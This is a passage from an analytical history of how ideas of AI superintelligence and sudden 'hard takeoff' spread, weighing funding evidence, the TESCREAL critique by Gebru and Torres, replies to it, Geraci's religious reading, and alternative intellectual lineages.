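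The clearest evidence on how names affect funding comes from the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to Internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar for companies that did little business online. A fashionable name can clearly raise the price investors will pay for a company's shares. But these were mostly small companies whose shares the public could trade during a bubble, while venture capitalists who invest in AI laboratories usually know the founders.

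The investment firm MMC Ventures reported in 2019 that startups labelled as AI companies raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology startups. It also examined 2,830 supposed AI startups in Europe and, for 40% of them, found no evidence that AI was important to their products. The label may have helped these companies raise money, but the funding gap could also reflect better technology or more ambitious founders.

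There is no comparable study of companies named for superintelligence, and the individual cases are hard to interpret. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and no product, and another $2 billion the following spring at a valuation of $32 billion. But Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, also raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. Her company, valued at $12 billion, is called Thinking Machines Lab, which differs by one word from the name of a 1980s supercomputer maker, Thinking Machines Corporation. The difference in valuation could be due to the name, to Sutskever's scientific reputation, or to what each company told its investors in private.

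There is even less evidence about whether a project's name affects hiring. Meta recruited many well-known researchers to its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, but it also offered some of them extraordinary pay, including signing bonuses of $100 million according to Altman, who was trying to keep his own staff. Nobody seems to have asked the recruits whether the name influenced their decision.

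## Critical histories and the replies to them

Scholars, journalists and members of these movements disagree about why AI companies came to pursue general intelligence and why some of their staff expected a sudden takeoff. Some trace the roots to eugenics, others to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and others to the Extropians list itself. Most of the people who wrote these histories have a stake in them.

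### Seven movements in one acronym

The best-known account is by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian. In 2023 they began using the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven movements, and in April 2024 they published their full argument in the journal *First Monday*. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they believe that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability are still widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

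Gebru and Torres also raise an engineering objection that doesn't depend on their history. In the abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to test a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

They needed the acronym because their sentences had become unmanageable. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres cited Bostrom as an example, since he has ties to nearly every movement on the list. The table follows the definitions Torres gave in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

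| Movement | What its supporters want | Claimed link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | To go beyond human limits through technology | "Backbone" of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | First organised transhumanist movement |
| Singularitarianism | A Singularity that brings abundance, perhaps through an intelligence explosion | A variety of transhumanism |
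| Cosmism | To merge with machines, settle space and eventually engineer spacetime | Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote its manifesto |
| Rationalism | To reason better | Grew out of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | To do the most good, often by calculating expected value | Rationalists turning to ethics |
| Longtermism | To protect the people who might live in the far future | Grew out of effective altruism |

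Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but considers the ideologies just as important. The thesis doesn't require every engineer to hold these beliefs. Globaïa notes in a guide to the paper that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to the movements.

Longtermism is one reason the idea of a hard takeoff could be influential without being widely believed. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the present population. Someone who reasons this way might devote a career to preventing an AI catastrophe they consider very unlikely. Gebru, who thought the argument was ridiculous, recalled hearing a version of it more than ten years earlier from someone who had been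 to an effective altruism conference.

### Which steps rest on documents

The claimed line of descent has five steps:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The Extropians organised it into a movement.
3. People from that movement started the singularitarian and rationalist groups.
4. Effective altruism and longtermism grew out of rationalism.
5. People from all these groups funded and founded AI laboratories, and brought eugenic values with them.

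Dated messages and a charter show that the singularitarians came from the Extropians, and there are good records of who funded the laboratories.

It is more doubtful that effective altruism descended from rationalism. It seems to have developed alongside rationalism and then partly merged with it. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened, and the philosophers who started Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009 were mainly concerned with global poverty. The movements later shared members and donors, and Bostrom's institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

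The link to eugenics depends much more on shared themes. The biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He used it for a hope similar to that of the Extropians, but they organised about thirty years later, and the shared word doesn't show that they got their ideas from him. An early Extropian text that credited him would be better evidence.

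Torres connects the two periods by distinguishing two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. Enthusiasts in the second, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, hoped to alter people directly. Torres describes transhumanism as "uncontroversially" a version of "liberal eugenics", meaning enhancement by individual choice. That choice is a large difference, because coercion, including forced sterilisation, is much of what made the earlier movement notorious. Torres replies that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice, but this is a prediction about policy, and tracing who influenced whom can't settle it.

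Some documents also show prejudice. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians list an email claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised and repudiated the email in 2023, though Torres objected that he had not withdrawn the claim itself. Bostrom also wrote in a paper on existential risk that humanity might become less intelligent if intellectually talented people had fewer children, an old worry of eugenicists. These documents are strong evidence about Bostrom's views, and the email shows that such views circulated on the list. Showing that they shaped the laboratories would require evidence that founders shared them or made decisions because of them.

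Gebru read the 2007 book on AGI that Goertzel had co-edited and then his cosmist manifesto, and concluded that he wanted AGI to create beings who would no longer be human. The manifesto is good evidence of Goertzel's motives. Torres treats Goertzel as more important because he "christened" AGI, but Shane Legg suggested the name.

The thesis is better at explaining why people wanted superintelligence than why some of them expected it to arrive suddenly. In Torres's description of singularitarianism, AI goes "very quickly" from human level to far above it. But Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian didn't require expecting such a rapid rise, and two Extropians, Max More and Robin Hanson, made some of the best early arguments against a sudden takeoff. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the movements as a "TESCREAList", so Hanson and Yudkowsky would both qualify, even though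 they have disagreed about sudden takeoff for decades.

### Replies from inside and outside the movements

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in a 2023 reply, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, that Gebru and Torres had merged rival philosophies into one reactionary movement and tried to discredit them all by linking their supporters to eugenics and right-wing politics. Hughes and Sennesh shared some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites, but wrote that each philosophy also had a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres had ignored. They repeated their case in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they also discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

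Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is an example of what the acronym leaves out, since the Extropians were mostly libertarians. He also has an obvious interest in separating transhumanism from eugenics. The charge of conspiracy is the weakest part of the reply, because Gebru and Torres describe conferences, donations and shared offices, most of which were public. The charge of guilt by association is stronger, though it depends on what the association is meant to prove. If two people belonged to the same small mailing list, one could well have learned an idea from the other, but it doesn't follow that they agreed about race or that the idea was false.

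Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, objected to the grouping in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Torres places Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in one family that shares a vision of the future but disagrees about the danger. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Brennan replied that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the Internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. This is a serious problem for the history of takeoff, because a label that covers both men hides the main disagreement between the two sides, which is whether AI will be another Internet or something far beyond human control.

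Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis was "highly polemical" and left out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that polemic was "in the eye of the beholder" and that the movement was dangerous enough to justify being upset. That may be so, but it doesn't address the omissions, which include the neural-network research that most of the laboratories' founders cite.

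Writers on both sides have personal reasons to care. Torres left evangelical Christianity, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", worked among longtermists for years, and now identifies as an "ardent apostate". Gebru said at the 2023 event that effective altruists' influence over AI funding was preventing her from doing her job. Brennan has friends at Anthropic. Torres knows from years inside the movement who worked with whom, but a former believer may overestimate how far other people shared the belief.

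Torres (2025) later broadened the charge in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, using "digital eugenics" for the wish to replace biological people with uploaded minds or independent AIs. There is evidence that some people in the industry want this. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity. But the new term covers cases without selective breeding, heredity or any human descendants. This broader meaning makes "eugenics" easier to apply to AGI, but it also makes the label weaker evidence of a link to the eugenics of the 1920s.

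### The religious reading

The religion scholar Robert Geraci had offered a different explanation fifteen years before the acronym. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit for it. He found all three in popular books about AI: complaints that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die; predictions that a world of machine intelligence will replace this one; and the expectation that people will enter it as uploaded minds.

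Geraci's comparison explains parts of the literature that aren't necessary to the argument for takeoff. Good's reasoning about machines that design machines doesn't depend on immortality, yet Moravec and Kurzweil both promised it, and both expected powerful computers to recreate the dead. That promise may matter a great deal to readers who have no opinion about the returns on self-improvement. The comparison also helps to explain why people formed communities around the idea and why they felt its arrival was urgent.

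In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30% had read at least one of these books, most often one by Moravec or Kurzweil. He recruited respondents through robotics websites, so the figure may not represent the profession, and reading a book doesn't imply believing it. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the subject. He also described Shinto priests in Japan performing rituals for new factory robots, to show that a culture can connect robots with religion without expecting an apocalypse.

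Geraci's category has the same fault as TESCREAL. His main texts are by Moravec and Kurzweil, who expected gradual change, so his account isn't specifically about a hard takeoff. In discussing the 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, he counted both Hanson and Vinge as authors "advancing faith in the Singularity", although Hanson had spent much of the previous decade asking Vinge and Yudkowsky for evidence.

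The comparison with the Rapture, the belief that Christ will suddenly take believers up to heaven, fits a hard takeoff better. The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" appears in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier later compared books about the Singularity in computer science departments to pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Torres also sees an echo of the Rapture. The Rapture and a hard takeoff are both sudden and end ordinary history. But the Rapture separates believers from everyone else, while Yudkowsky required Singularitarians to accept the same fate as the rest of humanity.

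Geraci argued in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018) that the resemblance to apocalyptic visions makes a takeoff less likely, because no such vision had yet come true. That record is a fair reason to check whether people believe a forecast because they find it comforting. But it is weak evidence about machines, because the result depends on which past forecasts one chooses for comparison. Predictions of a bomb that could destroy a city also sounded apocalyptic, and physicists built one in 1945. Whether the bomb would work depended on whether a chain reaction would sustain itself, and the corresponding question for AI is how much each improvement helps with the next.

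Geraci partly conceded this, writing that progress in hardware and software can at least be measured, unlike a prophet's dream. His technical objections, such as limited resources and the impossibility of endless exponential growth, don't depend on religion and are the stronger part of his case. He also judged that Moravec's vision was little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s, using Google's suggested email replies as his example of current AI. That judgement is out of date for machine intelligence, though nobody has uploaded a human mind.

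People in the industry also use the comparison to religion as an insult. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate. He had cited Yudkowsky as an influence, though Yudkowsky condemned such violence. Religion News Service reported that Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult", though Torres considers Andreessen part of the same secular religion.

### Journalists, participants and sociologists

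In *Extropia's Children*, a series published online in 2022, the novelist and technology journalist Jon Evans began with the teenage Yudkowsky on the Extropians list and followed the people and groups that came after him. The connections are real, but this approach can exaggerate the list's importance because it starts with the few who became influential, out of about 2,000 people who wrote to the list. To show that the list made the difference, a historian would also need to look at similar people who never joined.

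Max More has long claimed credit for defining transhumanism in its modern sense in a 1990 essay. The date supports his claim if "modern" excludes Julian Huxley's earlier use of the term. He doesn't get credit for the idea of hard takeoff, which he doubted in 1998. More recently he has written against AI "doomerism", which gives him a reason to present the movement he founded as optimistic.

Two books from 2025 give the online communities different amounts of weight. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist and trained astrophysicist, treats the Singularity as one of several implausible ideas that technology billionaires use to justify their power. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a better source on how such beliefs worked inside OpenAI. She interviewed about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former employees. She describes arguments between people who feared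 AGI and people who wanted to hurry it, but gives at least as much weight to ambition, money and the demand for ever more computing power. Hao is a strong critic of OpenAI, which declined to cooperate with her. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis has the opposite bias, since he relied on long conversations with his subject.

Sociological research has focused less on where the idea came from than on how a community keeps it in circulation. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the same 2024 issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student could meet an argument on a forum, get career advice based on it, and then win a prize for developing it. These institutions help explain how an idea from a 1990s mailing list could reach people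 born later. They could spread a sound argument as easily as a bad one. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how many members of the community expected a hard takeoff.

### Would the laboratories have had the idea anyway?

All these histories assume that the communities made a difference. The main rival account is that AI researchers would have reached the same idea without them, through the work of Good, Solomonoff and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and through science fiction.

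This account is strong for self-improvement, because a researcher could follow a whole line of work on it without ever hearing of seed AI. Good and Solomonoff had published their arguments before the Extropians list existed. Schmidhuber wrote his 1987 diploma thesis on programs that learn how to learn. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. In 2025 researchers built a more practical version, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a test. Klainerman says it modifies its own programming agent and checks the result on coding benchmarks, and that this may make it better at making further changes. He also mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model.

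But the people involved did not fall into separate groups. Legg could have learned about self-improving programs at the Swiss institute where he took his doctorate, which Schmidhuber co-directed, or from the singularitarians, with whom he also had close ties. His career therefore can't show which source mattered.

Engineers came to these ideas through science fiction more independently than the singularitarians did. Many of the graduate students Geraci met at Carnegie Mellon knew the ideas from novels, and Musk and Hassabis are devoted readers of the genre. Yudkowsky found the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's note to a short story, and Moravec, whom Geraci describes as influenced by Arthur C. Clarke, first published his forecast in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. Fiction could have given a founder the picture of a machine that suddenly escapes human control, but it is less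 likely to have supplied the reasons for expecting one or a policy for dealing with it.

The rival account is weaker on the speed of takeoff. Neither Good nor Solomonoff forecast a takeoff lasting days, and the detailed case for one lasting hours or weeks came from the mailing lists and related documents. Sutskever's 2016 email about a hard takeoff was a response to an essay from the same circles, though his later reasoning about neural networks and faster hardware might have led him to a similar policy without that essay.

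The history is only a rough test. Good's paper had been in print for 35 years, and Solomonoff's for 15, before anyone founded an institute to bring about an intelligence explosion, which suggests that publication alone was not enough. But computers were far too weak for most of that time, and better hardware might have revived the argument regardless of who was discussing it. A better test would be a laboratory that planned for a hard takeoff without any contact with the communities. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, but it was founded in 2023, when anyone could read OpenAI's plans.
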